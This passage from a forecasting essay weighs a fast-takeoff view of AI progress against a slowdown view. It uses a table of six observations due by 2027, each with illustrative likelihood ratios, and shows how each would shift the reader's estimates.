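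Demand for the best models is holding up too. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* found that weekly requests to these models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November, compared with 1.4-fold for all its models. The Business Times reports that Anthropic's shares rose 17% above their offer price when trading began on 19 November. Companies with eager customers and investors can keep buying compute, so a funding shortage in 2027 looks less likely. However, Ord's argument about diminishing returns doesn't depend on a funding shortage.

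### What would separate the two views

An observation is a good test if its probability is very different under the two views. The table lists six that could occur by the end of 2027. The probabilities are illustrative and meant to be replaced with the reader's own.

| Observation | Chance on the fast view | Chance on the slowdown view | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
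| OpenAI's 80% horizon on real research tasks passes one hour by June | 60% | 15% | 4 | 0.5 |
| Outside evaluators find capabilities growing at least 1.5 times as fast as before at a second company | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.5 |
| An AI proposes and tests a major new training method largely by itself | 50% | 10% | 5 | 0.6 |
| Experts rate AI's work on week-long projects in law, medicine or management as equal to their own | 40% | 8% | 5 | 0.7 |
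| OpenAI's log-perplexity falls below 0.70 on the same dataset | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Major AI companies cut their planned compute spending for 2028 | 10% | 25% | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Real research tasks are probably the best early test, because Naam and the AI Futures Project expect such different results and OpenAI has already published the figures twice. A horizon of more than an hour would raise the fast view's weight from 40% to 73%, and a shorter one would lower it to 24%.

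Running the test at a second company has become more practical because OpenAI has agreed to allow some form of embedded outside evaluators. The absence of the perplexity result would be more informative than its presence, because both views are consistent with continued progress in pre-training, while a sudden return to the old pace would be hard to reconcile with an approaching intelligence explosion.

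Expert work in other professions tests the step from SAR to TED-AI. METR didn't study that step, so a reader who accepts everything METR found might still give TED-AI a low probability. The fourth row matters most for that reader.

A cut in spending is harder to interpret. Companies might cut because returns are falling, which would support the slowdown view, or because governments have agreed on limits. Agreed limits would make a deliberate slowdown more likely but give little evidence about how fast AI could otherwise improve.

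Multiplying all the ratios together would count some of the evidence twice. If OpenAI's agents pass the one-hour mark, outside evaluators are more likely to find an acceleration too. Multiplying 4 by 3 would raise the fast view's weight to 89%, but if the second finding has a ratio of only 1.5 once the first is known, the weight is 80%.

The forecasts within each view also need updating. By June 2027, only half a year will remain before the deadline. If no SAR seems close by then, the fast view can no longer support a 50% chance of TED-AI by December, no matter how much weight a reader now gives that view. A reader in that position should rerun the calculation for the end of 2028.
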